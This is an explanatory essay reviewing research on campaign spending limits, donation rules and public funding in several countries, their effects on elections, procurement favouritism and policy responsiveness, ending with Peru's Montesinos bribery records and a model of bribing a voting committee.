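Incumbents, the politicians already in office, usually raise money more easily than challengers because donors expect them to win. A spending limit takes away part of that advantage. But incumbents are also better known, and a challenger may need to outspend them to make up for that, in which case a limit protects the incumbent. Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *The Impact of Campaign Finance Rules on Candidate Selection and Electoral Outcomes*, find both arguments in the theoretical literature. Older American research gives some support to the second argument, because it found that extra spending won more votes for challengers than for incumbents.

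In the model in *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017), a spending limit could bring in new candidates by making their money win more votes. Each candidate's share of the vote equals their share of all the effective spending in the race. If everyone's money is equally effective and a newcomer's rivals spend 200,000 between them, the newcomer's first unit of spending wins about 1/200,000 of the vote. If a limit holds the rivals' total to 100,000, the same unit wins twice as much.

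In general, a candidate stands only if

*a* ÷ *c* > *Y*

where *a* is how effective the candidate's spending is, *c* is how hard the candidate finds it to raise a unit of money, and *Y* is the total effective spending in the race. A higher limit raises *Y*, and the first people to drop out are those who are unpopular or find fundraising hard. Among those who stay, candidates who were already spending less than the limit lose votes to those who spend up to it. The model doesn't assume that incumbents are the big spenders, so whether a limit hurts them is a question for evidence.

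### Britain's county and borough seats

For *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), Alexander Fouirnaies collected the accounts of more than 70,000 British parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019. A candidate's spending limit has always depended on the number of voters and on whether the seat is a county (mostly rural) or a borough (mostly urban). In 1885 the limit was £1,190 in a county seat with 10,000 voters and £620 in a borough of the same size. Later reforms narrowed this gap, and by 2019 the limits for seats with 70,000 voters were £15,000 in a county and £12,900 in a borough.

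The reforms changed limits more in counties than in boroughs, so Fouirnaies could compare what happened afterwards in the two kinds of seat. A national swing or new technology that affected both equally would not distort the comparison.

The appendix to *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* gives the effects of raising the limit by £10,000, adjusted for inflation. Average spending rose by about £5,300, and about one fewer candidate ran for every 20 seats. Incumbents' vote share rose by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Labour candidates lost about 1 point, probably because they had less money than their opponents. Conservatives increased their spending by about £5,800, while Labour candidates increased theirs by only about £1,800.

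The result for incumbents is barely distinguishable from zero in the main analysis, and nearly disappears when Fouirnaies defines constituencies differently. The findings also depend heavily on one reform in 1918, when Parliament cut the average limit by about £107,000 in counties and £25,000 in boroughs, in recent prices. Without the elections before 1918, the estimated effect of a £10,000 increase in the limit on average spending falls from £5,300 to about £1,100. The 1918 law also gave the vote to many women and to millions of working-class men. If that changed politics more in the counties than in the boroughs, some of the effect attributed to the spending limit may have come from the wider franchise. The estimated loss to Labour is more robust, and stays at about 1 point without the early elections.

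An earlier version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies, 2018), also looked at whether high limits favour rich candidates. There are no records of candidates' wealth, so Fouirnaies used knighthoods, peerages and other honours as a rough substitute. Raising the limit by £100,000 seemed to increase the share of candidates with a title by 7 to 11 percentage points, but in the strictest tests the increase could have been due to chance.

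These results are hard to apply to Britain today, because few candidates spend close to their limit and a slightly lower one would make no difference to the rest. Cagé and Dewitte (2025), in *It Takes Money to Make MPs*, found that the average candidate spent 73 per cent of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911, but only 33 per cent between 2001 and 2017. The growing number of candidates from small parties explains only part of the drop, since spending by the three main parties fell about as steeply. Many campaign managers told researchers that they did not have enough money.

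Yet the link between spending and votes has grown stronger over the long run, and since the 1960s it has grown most in marginal seats, which either main party could win. Cagé and Dewitte compared the same candidates across elections, which removes the effect of lasting qualities such as charisma, but they don't claim to have measured exactly how many votes candidates gain by spending. Their findings suggest a limit matters most in the few places where parties concentrate their money.

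There is less evidence from Canada, but it is similar. Avis and colleagues cite a 2008 study of federal elections by Milligan and Rekkas, which found that higher spending limits were associated with more spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout. The study compared districts with different limits, and those districts may also have differed in other ways.

### Brazil's accidental experiment

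Brazil introduced spending limits for mayoral candidates in 2015, after investigators found that construction companies had been paying for campaigns with money from corrupt public contracts. The limit in each town was 100,000 reais (about $30,000) or 70 per cent of the most any candidate there had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. The limit was therefore above 100,000 reais only in towns where a candidate had spent more than 142,857 reais in 2012.

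The limits should therefore have risen smoothly, but officials adjusted the two kinds for inflation over different periods. If the biggest spender in a town had spent just under 142,857 reais in 2012, the town's limit for 2016 was 108,039 reais. If the biggest spender had spent just over that amount, the limit was about 133,700 reais, or 24 per cent more. Towns close to the cutoff were otherwise much alike, and no one in 2012 could have known that spending a few extra reais would affect the 2016 limit, so Avis and colleagues could compare the two groups almost as if officials had assigned the limits at random.

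Towns with the lower limit had 9 per cent more candidates, or roughly one extra candidate for every four towns. The average candidate was 40 per cent less wealthy, and mayors were 11 percentage points less likely to win re-election. Just under half of the mayors who stood again were re-elected, so this is a large effect for such a small difference in the limit. The published version, *Money and Politics* (2022), reports effects in the same directions.

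The Supreme Court had also banned corporate donations in 2015, which could have hurt the incumbents who relied on them. The ban applied in every town, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. The online appendix to *Money and Politics* also shows that the higher limit raised the chance of re-election by about 13 percentage points for mayors who had relied more on corporate money and 18 points for those who had relied on it less.

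Avis and colleagues also used their model to simulate halving the limit from 100,000 to 50,000 reais. They estimated that this would reduce the average incumbent's vote share by 6 percentage points, but by only 3 points if no new candidates could enter. A limit might therefore hurt incumbents less in a country where two parties dominate and newcomers have little chance. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right.

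The Brazilian study has the cleanest design of any on spending limits, but it covers one election in towns near a particular level of spending. In most towns no candidate came close to the limit. Brazil also gives candidates free broadcasting time and has no equivalent of a super PAC, so candidates who reach the limit there have fewer lawful ways to get more advertising than candidates in the United States.

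### Limits and refunds in France

France has a similar cutoff at 9,000 inhabitants. In local districts above it, candidates must obey a spending limit, and since 1995 the state has refunded what they spend of their own money, up to half the limit, if they get more than 5 per cent of the vote. Smaller districts have neither a limit nor a refund. Broberg and colleagues compared districts just above and just below the cutoff in elections to departmental councils, which run local services such as social assistance and roads.

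| Who won | Just below 9,000 inhabitants | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent | 68% | 54% |
| The runner-up from last time | 2% | 7% |
| Someone who had not stood last time | 29% | 38% |

These differences are large. Incumbents in the larger districts were less likely to stand again, and those who did got fewer votes. Unlike in Brazil, the total number of candidates did not change, but the previous runner-up was 8 percentage points more likely to stand again. Runners-up who did also seem to have won more votes.

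Refunds and limits start at the same population threshold, which makes their effects hard to separate. Broberg and colleagues therefore looked at elections in 1992 and 1994, when the larger districts had limits but not yet refunds, and found no effect of limits alone. Candidates' accounts also suggest that refunds mattered more, since few candidates had reached the limit before or after 1995. Before refunds, left-wing candidates contributed an average of 3 per cent of the limit from their own money, and right-wing candidates 14 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 31 and 34 per cent. The left also won more seats, although that result is less certain.

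The test using the 1992 and 1994 elections shows only that a looser limit had no effect on its own, because the 1995 reform also cut the limits by 30 per cent. However, a limit that few candidates reach is unlikely to have much effect, so the refunds are the more plausible explanation.

The same rules had no detectable effect in municipal elections, where voters choose between party lists. A candidate for mayor can ask others on the list to help pay for the campaign, so a refund may matter less. Another version of the paper, *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (2022), adds that municipal campaigns spend more, so each additional euro probably wins fewer votes. The national context matters too, since both French results come from elections without paid political advertising on television or radio.

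### What does a vote cost?

Limits can only change results if spending wins votes. Bekkouche and colleagues tested this with France's 1995 ban on donations from companies and other organisations. The ban first applied in the 1997 election, which President Chirac called early, so candidates had little time to find other donors. Some candidates had relied heavily on company money while others in the same party had not, and those who lost more funding did worse at the polls. The study is also some of the best evidence that a rule about who may donate can change election results.

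The study's estimates for France and Britain imply a rough price. An extra €500 to €1,000 went with a gain of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for the candidate. In a constituency where 40,000 people vote, that is 80 to 120 votes:

€500 ÷ 120 votes ≈ €4 a vote

€1,000 ÷ 80 votes = €12.50 a vote

At those prices, a British candidate who spent a full £20,000 (about €23,000) would gain between 1,800 and 5,500 votes, though the real number would be lower because each additional euro wins fewer votes than the last. Candidates can therefore still spend enough within the limit to decide a close seat, but hardly ever enough to win a safe one.

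Other estimates are similar. Cagé and Dewitte calculate that €905 of extra spending was associated with 119 more votes in an average British seat, or €7.60 a vote. For Brazilian mayoral elections, Avis and colleagues estimate that one more vote costs challengers $6.60 and incumbents $8.10. In their model, incumbents pay more per vote because they already spend more, not because they campaign badly.

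Researchers still disagree about how much it costs to win a vote. *The petit effect of campaign spending on votes* (2022), which also uses changes in political finance rules and multiparty elections, reports that spending has a small effect. Bekkouche and colleagues found that far-right candidates gained fewer votes for their money than others, but did better in districts where voting for the far right carried less stigma. A rich donor would have to spend more to win votes for an unpopular cause, although the cost might fall as the cause became more respectable.

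The evidence is mixed on whether big spending scares off rivals. When incumbents in France had more money for reasons unrelated to their popularity, more challengers stood against them, and those challengers spent more. But in Britain and Brazil, higher spending limits led to fewer candidates. The results may differ because a limit affects every candidate's plans while one incumbent's windfall doesn't, but no one has tested this explanation.

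### Donors and outside spending in the United States

American states set their own limits on donations to state candidates, so researchers can compare elections before and after a state changes its rules. Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo (2006), in *Competition Policy for Elections*, studied state assembly elections from 1980 to 2001 and found that limits on donations narrowed winning margins. The effect was weaker for the incumbents who had passed the limits, perhaps because legislators write rules that suit themselves. If so, limits designed by a neutral body might help challengers more.

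*Citizens United* offers a stronger test, because the Supreme Court imposed the change on the states. About half of them had banned companies or unions from spending independently on state elections, and the ruling made those bans unenforceable in January 2010. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Klumpp, Mialon and Williams compared these states with those that had no such bans. They estimated that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 points or more in several states.

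Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, also found that Republicans gained in the states that lost their bans. This fits with companies having more to spend than unions, which gained the same freedom. The main doubt is about timing, because Republicans won a landslide in November 2010 and then redrew many state legislative districts. If the landslide was larger in those states, these comparisons would overstate the ruling's effect.

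Harvey (2019) examined members of the House of Representatives from the affected states and concluded that the Supreme Court has little empirical basis for treating donations and spending differently. Evidence that independent spending changes who holds office makes it more likely that politicians care who pays for it, but doesn't show that they give anything in return.

Outside spending also seems to make incumbents more likely to lose. A study of 33 years of state legislative elections, summarised by the Public Affairs Council, an association for lobbying and public affairs professionals, found that before 2010 a ban on corporate independent spending made an incumbent 3.6 percentage points less likely to lose. That is a substantial effect, because only 5 per cent of incumbents lost over the whole period.

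Looser limits helped incumbents in Brazil, while freer outside spending hurt them in the United States. Both results fit the model, in which a limit helps whoever would otherwise have been outspent. A limit on candidates restrains incumbents who raise a lot of money, but a ban on corporate spending can protect incumbents, because some of the outsiders it restrains want to remove them.

### Public money

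Since 2017, Seattle has given each voter four publicly funded $25 vouchers to donate to candidates. Candidates who accept them must obey limits on donations and spending. Griffith and Noonan (2022), in *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, compared Seattle with similar cities before and after the change. The number of donors more than quadrupled, the number of candidates rose by 86 per cent, and incumbents did much worse. These effects are big, but they come from one city and only a few elections, and other local disputes could also have turned voters against incumbents.

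New York City matches small donations from residents with up to $8 of public money for every $1. A $10 donation can therefore bring a candidate $90, which makes it worthwhile to ask for money in poorer neighbourhoods. There is good evidence that matching broadens the range of people who donate, but its effect on who wins is less clear. Women won a majority on the city council for the first time in 2021, but matching may have had little to do with it, because term limits had forced many members out that year and the city was using ranked-choice voting in its primaries for the first time.

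A few American states offer candidates enough public money to run a whole campaign. A study summarised by the Public Affairs Council found that full public funding made incumbents 2.6 percentage points less likely to lose. Other research has found closer races where candidates accepted state money, but Broberg and colleagues point out that candidates choose whether to take it. Candidates who accept the money may differ from those who decline it in ways that also affect the result.

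Spending limits may explain why public money seems to protect incumbents in American states but hurt them in France. American candidates who take a full grant usually have to agree not to spend more, so a challenger can match a well-known incumbent's budget but can't exceed it. French challengers were well below their limit when the refunds began, so they had room to spend more. If this is right, public funding helps challengers most when it raises the minimum budget available to serious candidates without also imposing a low maximum.

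### When money moves elsewhere

Candidates who reach a spending limit can look for other ways to spend. In Avis and colleagues' model, candidates put money into unreported campaigning, such as buying votes, only after they reach the limit on ordinary spending. Avis and colleagues assume that this money is less effective, so a limit lowers the number of votes a candidate gains per dollar even if total spending stays the same.

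British law limited candidates' spending but set no limit for national parties until 2000. Cagé and Dewitte show that national parties' election spending grew between 1950 and 1970 until it roughly equalled that of all local campaigns combined. The limits on candidates were not the only cause, because television was also making national campaigns more important. Local accounts also leave out whatever a party spends in a marginal seat before the candidate's limit applies.

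Brazil's ban on corporate donations had the side effect of making candidates' personal wealth more useful, at least until Congress tightened the limits on self-funding in 2019. Candidates supplied 25 per cent of their campaign money themselves in 2012 and 40 per cent in 2016, after the ban. In towns with the higher spending limit, about three quarters of the extra money that candidates raised was their own.

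In Seattle, money moved to independent spending. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's political committee for the 2019 council elections, far more than the candidates could spend. Most of the candidates the committee supported lost, partly because the size of the donation became a campaign issue.

No one knows how much money moves to other channels, since much of it goes unreported. This affects studies of election results less than studies of spending, because votes reflect everything a campaign did, including what it hid. The lower limit in Brazil reduced mayors' chances of re-election, which would not have happened if they had fully replaced the lost spending with something equally effective. In the United States, a super PAC is a much closer substitute for a candidate's own campaign, so a similar limit on candidates would probably have less effect.

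The existing studies also provide little evidence about the very largest donors. A Brazilian mayoral candidate could spend about $30,000, and a British parliamentary candidate can spend little more than that, so neither case shows what happens when two people give £72 million to one party.

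## Do limits on political money change what governments do?

Limits on political money can reduce the favours that governments do for donors, at least where officials have a lot of discretion over public contracts. The evidence that limits change broader policy, such as tax, is weaker. Even in countries where the state pays for much of what parties do, governments follow the opinions of richer citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens, so donations can't be the only reason for this gap.

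A donor can gain whichever party governs, so election results don't show whether limits on political money change what governments do. A builder who gives to both leading candidates for mayor has an ally in office whoever wins. A spending limit might also help elect a challenger who then awards contracts just as the old mayor did. Researchers therefore have to examine laws and contracts directly. Campaign promises are a poor substitute, although limits can change them too. ProMarket's *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (2026) reports that France's ban made candidates talk less about local politics and more about national issues.

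### Contracts for donors in Colombia

Colombian mayors sign all their towns' contracts and can award most of them without an open tender. Researchers can match donors to contractors by national identity number to see which donors later got public work. One donor gave $3,000 to the 2011 campaign of the mayor of Amalfi, 22 per cent of the money it raised. The donor then signed 86 contracts with the town, worth more than half a million dollars, and won only five of them by competitive tender.

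Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2021), in *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?*, tested whether tighter limits make such deals less common. Like the Brazilian study, they compared towns on either side of a cutoff, in this case 25,000 registered voters, where the total a campaign may collect jumps from about $17,000 to $32,000. In towns with the looser limit, the top donor's share of campaign money was 9.1 percentage points higher, a donor to the winner received three more contracts, and cost overruns on donors' contracts were 214 per cent larger.

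The looser limit seems to have had its effect by making mayors depend more on a few donors. In their 2020 working paper, Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz found that the two largest donors gave more under the looser limit while everyone else gave the same. Elections were about as close in both groups of towns, and the mayors had similar experience and disciplinary records, so a study of election results would have missed the effect.

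Few towns are close to the threshold, so the estimates are imprecise. In the working paper, the margin of error for the number of extra contracts runs from about 0.7 to 6. The study also can't separate the effects of contribution limits from those of spending limits, because Colombian law sets the same ceiling for what a campaign collects and spends. No donor may give more than a tenth of that amount, so all three limits rise together.

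*Pay-to-play* (Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño, 2025) followed Colombian donors for much longer, using contracts from 2012 to 2025. It compared the same people and firms before and after they donated. Donors became 28 per cent more likely to win contracts, and their contracts were 17 per cent more valuable. The advantage lasted up to eight years, even though only 3.7 per cent of donors gave in more than one election.

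People who had donated to the runner-up also gained compared with people who had not donated. A winning candidate's gratitude does not easily explain this gain. Donors may also get to know officials who stay when the mayor leaves, or learn how the town awards its contracts.

After the 2023 elections, the researchers ran a nationwide experiment with Colombia's Inspector General, who can investigate mayors. They sent randomly chosen mayors a letter about the rules on giving contracts to donors. Some letters showed that a copy had gone to the Inspector General or to investigative journalists, and some included a list of the town's donors and their recent contracts. Mayors changed their behaviour only when the letter included the list and showed that a copy had gone to the Inspector General. In those towns, donors were 30 per cent less likely to receive contracts than donors in the comparison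 group.

This is unusually strong evidence about enforcement because the researchers chose the towns at random. Neither a reminder of the law nor the prospect of press attention had an effect by itself. The letters also had no effect on favours for donors from earlier elections, so they worked only while the relationship was new.

In the 2025 study's economic model of the contract market, however, a complete ban on donations would leave the public worse off, because some productive firms that donate would stop competing for contracts. That result depends on assumptions about firms' costs that are much harder to check than the experiment. The model also covers only the contract market, and a ban might change other things.

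### Lithuania's ban on corporate donations

Lithuania banned donations from companies in January 2012. Baltrunaite collected 250,000 government contracts from before and after the ban for *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (2017). Before the ban, firms that donated were more likely to win contracts than other bidders. The ban reduced their chance of winning by five percentage points compared with firms that had not donated.

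Lithuania monitored its tenders strictly, and bidders submitted sealed offers, but Baltrunaite suggests that officials leaked information about rival bids to donors. Before the ban, donors more often won by a narrow margin, as a firm would if it knew its rivals' bids. The ban made a difference only in tenders with several bidders, which fits this explanation because a firm bidding alone has no rival bids to learn about.

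After the ban, former donors cut their prices by an estimated 24 per cent. They had won 29 per cent of all contracts, and public purchasing was about 14 per cent of GDP, so the extra cost to the state had been roughly

0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24 ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent of GDP.

This figure is very rough because it assumes that donors' contracts were of average size. It is still far more than the parties could have received in donations, which suggests that firms paid much less for political influence than it cost the public.

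The same law introduced state funding for parties and halved the maximum gift from an individual. In 2011, private donations made up 43 per cent of the largest parties' income, and nearly all of that money came from companies. A year later, the state supplied 66 per cent of their income. The ban might have worked less well if parties had still been short of money.

In the Czech Republic, donors' contracts depended more on who governed. *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts* (2019) examined changes in the control of regional governments between 2007 and 2014. Firms that had given more to a party got more public work when that party gained power and less when it lost power. To protect its contracts against a change of government, a firm would have had to support both sides.

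### State policy after *Citizens United*

The best American evidence on policy comes from the 23 states whose bans on independent spending ended with *Citizens United*. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) found that, among states with consistent records, independent spending rose by 127 per cent in the affected states and 48 per cent elsewhere. Companies' share of this spending also grew relative to that of unions.

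Gilens and colleagues then compared each affected state with a weighted average of unaffected states. They chose the weights so that the average corporate tax rate closely matched the affected state's from 2000 to 2009. If the two rates diverged after 2010, the ruling was a likely cause. They estimate that the ruling lowered the top corporate tax rate by about 4 per cent, and by 8 per cent in the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions. These are percentages of the tax rate, so a 4 per cent cut would lower a 7 per cent rate to about 6.7 per cent.

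The affected states also made it harder to win large sums by suing companies. The study found no clear change in laws on abortion, guns or the compulsory purchase of property. These results fit better with companies getting what they particularly wanted than with a general shift to the right after Republicans gained seats in these states. A general shift could explain the tax cuts, but it should also have changed abortion and gun laws.

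Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling and found no detectable effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special deals for individual firms. They compared average changes in affected and unaffected states, which they argue is more reliable than using a weighted mix because it leaves researchers less room for judgement.

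The two studies are largely compatible. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 per cent, so their results are consistent with a fall of 4 per cent. Together, the studies suggest that a large tax cut is unlikely but a small one is possible. In a brief for the Cato Institute (2023), Slattery and colleagues concluded that corporate spending was unlikely to drive tax policy "substantially". Their evidence supports that conclusion better than a claim of no effect.

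Other American results, including the share-price study of close elections, also suggest small effects. *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (2021) used changes in state rules on corporate donations and found little evidence that insurance companies benefited from being allowed to donate.

The effects may be larger in Colombia and Lithuania because a contract goes to one firm, which keeps the whole profit. A lower corporate tax rate helps every profitable company, including those that spent nothing to get it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Contracts are also easier to trace than favours in legislation, because researchers can match a donor's name to a contract payment.

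### How researchers measure whose opinions count

Other researchers study whose wishes governments carry out. They collect old survey questions about specific proposals, such as cutting a tax or joining an alliance. They calculate support among poorer and richer respondents, then check whether the government adopted the proposal within four or five years. Policy responsiveness is how closely these decisions follow each group's opinions.

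One way to score a decision is by the share of each income group that wanted the outcome. This is the share that supported the proposal if the government adopted it, and the share that did not if the government didn't adopt it. The following proposals are from the appendix to Mathisen (2022), *Affluence and influence in a social democracy*, a study of Norway. "Poor" and "affluent" mean people near the 10th and 90th percentiles of income.

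| Proposal | Support: poor | Support: affluent | Adopted? | Got their way: poor | Got their way: affluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut tax on high incomes (1983) | 17% | 37% | Yes | 17% | 37% |
| Ban private hospitals (1984) | 69% | 45% | No | 31% | 55% |
| Bill on income regulation (1988) | 67% | 46% | Yes | 67% | 46% |

These were among the most divisive economic proposals in the Norwegian surveys. Usually rich and poor want much the same things, which makes unequal influence hard to detect. Suppose a survey covers 100 proposals and the two groups have identical opinions on 90 of them. On the other 10, 60 per cent of one group is in favour and 60 per cent of the other is against. If the government sides with the rich on all 10, then 60 per cent of the rich and 40 per cent of the poor get their way each time, a gap of 20 points. Averaged over all 100 proposals, the gap is

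(90 × 0 + 10 × 20) ÷ 100 = 2 points.

If the rich and the poor agree on 90 of 100 proposals, a government that completely ignored the poor would look almost fair. Researchers can drop those 90, but that leaves only 10 decisions, and an unbiased government might side with the rich on seven or eight of them by chance.

### Unequal responsiveness without American campaign finance

Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2018) examined more than 800 survey questions from Germany, which funds campaigns "entirely differently from the US". Between 1980 and 2013, government decisions were clearly associated with the opinions of the rich but had no association, or even a negative one, with the opinions of the poor.

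Norway is an even harder test for the idea that campaign money explains the bias. Its parties get about two thirds of their income from the state, television carries almost no political advertising, and incomes are relatively equal. Mathisen studied only proposals on which support among the poor and the affluent differed by at least 10 percentage points. Those unpopular with the affluent had a 13 per cent chance of adoption, against 59 per cent for those popular with them. Popularity among the poor raised the chance only from 28 to 33 per cent, a difference that could easily be random.

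But Norway also differed from the United States in ways that suggest money matters less there. The opinions of poor Norwegians had a substantial effect on economic policy. Education counted for more than income, so policy tended to reflect the opinions of well-educated people on low incomes, but not those of rich people with little education. American research had found that income counted for more than education. Campaign finance may be part of the reason, but Norway also has stronger unions, a more generous welfare state and a large oil income, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the effects of these differences.

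*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) covered about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. On average, 53.7 per cent of the poorest fifth got the outcome they wanted, compared with 55.1 per cent of the middle and 57.1 per cent of the richest fifth. The outcome was closer to the preferences of the rich in 64 per cent of cases.

Part of this gap may have nothing to do with influence. The richest fifth were less keen on change: 48.0 per cent supported the average proposal, against 51.3 per cent of the poorest fifth. If governments had ignored public opinion and adopted a quarter of all proposals at random, the rich would still have come out ahead by about

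(0.75 − 0.25) × 3.3 ≈ 1.6 points,

nearly half the measured gap. Anything that makes laws hard to change therefore gives the rich a small advantage without anyone paying for it.

The results also depend on the measure. When Persson and Sundell counted how often the majority of each group got its way, the figure was 51 per cent for the middle class, 48 for the rich and 40 for the poor. The poor do worst on both measures, but the second does not support the idea that the rich defeat the middle class. All of these studies measure correlation, which could arise partly because politicians sometimes persuade the public as well as following it.

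Persson and Sundell found no link between the size of the gap and how far countries required campaigns to disclose donations. This is weak evidence about limits, because they measured no other campaign finance rules, such as contribution limits, spending limits or public funding. Their test also relied on changes within each country over time, so it could show little about countries whose rules stayed the same.

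This research is hard to apply to very large donors for a more basic reason. The richest fifth of a country includes many engineers and head teachers but hardly any billionaires. Ordinary surveys reach too few very rich people to measure their opinions. The European studies show that governments respond more to the well-off than to the poor even where campaigns are cheap, but the studies don't show how much a person with £36 million to give could change.

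### Which causes can campaign finance law reach?

One likely cause of the bias is that politicians mostly come from the educated middle class and share its opinions. This explanation fits the Norwegian evidence on education and doesn't require politicians to be rich. In tax data, the median wealth of Norway's members of parliament is zero. Campaign finance law can somewhat change who stands for office, as in Brazil, where lower spending limits attracted less wealthy candidates, but it has much less effect on whether parties choose graduates or manual workers.

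Limits on campaign money mostly don't restrict lobbying. Tax was among the three subjects American companies lobbied on most in every year of the decade before Slattery and colleagues published their study. They suggest that *Citizens United* may have changed little because the old bans had never really limited corporate influence. A contribution limit can make lobbying less effective if donors get meetings that other people can't. But a company that can't donate can still hire former officials and send experts to every committee hearing. Restricting those activities takes separate laws on lobbying and on jobs for former officials.

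Poorer citizens are also less likely to vote in many countries, which gives politicians less reason to please them. Persson and Sundell found no link between turnout and the gap, but they had only overall turnout figures, not separate ones for rich and poor. In later work on almost 300,000 people in 32 European countries, they also examined vote choices, since people may vote for parties that don't carry out the policies those voters prefer. Campaign finance law affects turnout and vote choices only indirectly, through how many voters campaigns can reach and what those voters learn. Easier registration or compulsory voting would affect turnout much more.

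Governments' dependence on private investment is the cause that campaign finance law can do least about. Politicians need the jobs and taxes that companies bring, so a firm can bargain over where it builds without donating to anyone. Slattery and colleagues used records of 400 large deals in which American states and cities gave tax breaks and other subsidies to firms that agreed to locate or expand there. The average deal was worth $164 million over 10 years, or about $109,000 a job, in return for a promised 1,500 jobs and $840 million of investment.

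Firms that can't easily leave have more reason to spend money on politics. Disney can't move Disneyland out of Anaheim, California, and it spent $1.2 million on the 2016 city council election. The city had given it an estimated $1 billion in tax breaks over 20 years.

Investment dependence explains low corporate taxes and generous subsidies well, but it can't explain all of the bias towards the affluent. In Norway, the opinions of the poor counted for least on moral questions and foreign policy, and moral questions such as abortion law rarely affect where companies invest.

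## Which parts of a political system cost most to buy?

How much influence money buys in a country depends not only on limits on donations and spending, but also on how many people a buyer has to win over and how hard each of them can bargain. In Peru in the late 1990s, for which unusually detailed records of bribes survive, television channels cost far more to bribe than judges or legislators. Economic models help explain why, and suggest that a legislature can be surprisingly cheap to buy when the buyer can play its members off against each other.

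### The Montesinos records

Alberto Fujimori, Peru's president from 1990 to 2000, relied on an intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran much of the state in secret. Peru still had elections, courts and private media, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them. He demanded receipts, had people sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records, along with evidence from trials and congressional inquiries, to compile a price list of his bribes for 1998 to 2000.

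| Who took the money | Typical price a month | Estimated total a month | What Montesinos got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | $250,000 for all judges | Favourable rulings, including one that let Fujimori seek a third term |
| Legislators | $5,000–$20,000 | Under $300,000 | A majority in Congress, and informants in opposition parties |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels | Control of the news |

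Judges were cheap to bribe partly because most had no job security. By 1997 the government had moved 73 per cent of them to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. Montesinos could also steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge in the lower courts, and in the Supreme Court he needed the votes of only three of the five judges.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in their parties and pass on information. One of the 12 signed a promise to "directly receive instructions" from Montesinos.

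The owners of Channel 2 signed a stricter contract. For $500,000 a month, they let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and agreed not to mention any candidate without written approval. Montesinos remarked that one opposition candidate's press conference "never existed" after no bribed channel covered it.

Montesinos was willing to pay most to disable television, and McMillan and Zoido infer from this that television was the strongest check on the government. The largest channel alone cost about five times as much as all the opposition politicians. One reason they give is that Montesinos needed only some of the legislators and judges, but every popular channel. The other is that judges and opposition politicians depend on the public hearing about abuses. A television broadcast tells people about an abuse and lets them know that everyone else has heard too, so they can expect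 others to join a protest.

The way the government fell supports this argument. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 the channel repeatedly showed a tape of Montesinos handing $15,000 to an opposition congressman. Other channels soon aired it too, and the government collapsed.

Peru is only one case, and the prices are an imperfect measure of how much each institution mattered. Television owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have tempted them. The total for judges is partly a guess. Montesinos could also misjudge what was worth buying, as he did with Channel N.

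Montesinos was also buying on behalf of a government, with public money, and could offer tax relief or a favourable court ruling as well as cash. Baruch Ivcher, who then controlled Channel 2, later said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. The government took away Ivcher's citizenship, and with it the right to own a channel, which a private buyer couldn't have done. Exposure also doesn't always bring a government down. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings in which President Kuchma ordered officials to manipulate an election, and Kuchma survived the protests. Fujimori was already weaker, because Peru's economy was struggling and many people thought the election that May had been rigged.

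### Buying a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a group can cost almost nothing, though it seems natural that it should cost more than bribing one person. Suppose three neighbours own a green space together and vote on whether to sell it to a developer at a very low price. Each would lose 10,000 from the sale, so all three oppose it. The developer promises each neighbour 1 for voting yes, and another 10,000 if that vote is decisive.

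| How the other two vote | Neighbour's result from voting no | Neighbour's result from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −10,000 + 10,001 = 1 |
| Both yes | −10,000 | −10,000 + 1 = −9,999 |

Each neighbour gains 1 by voting yes, whatever the others do. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive. The developer pays 3 in total, and the neighbours together lose 30,000. If one person with the same preferences had owned the land, the developer would have had to pay more than 10,000.

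The developer must be able to see how each neighbour voted, and the neighbours must believe the promise. The developer must also look able to pay the 20,002 owed if exactly two of them voted yes, even though that never happens. An earlier version, *Bribing Voters* (2000), adds that a buyer may save on bribes if the committee overestimates the buyer's wealth. A large fortune can therefore influence a vote even if its owner spends hardly any of it, which may be one reason recorded political spending looks small next to the favours firms receive.

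If the vote is secret, the developer can pay only according to the result and has to compensate two neighbours in full, which costs about 20,000. If the sale needs unanimous consent, every yes vote is decisive and the cost rises to 30,000.

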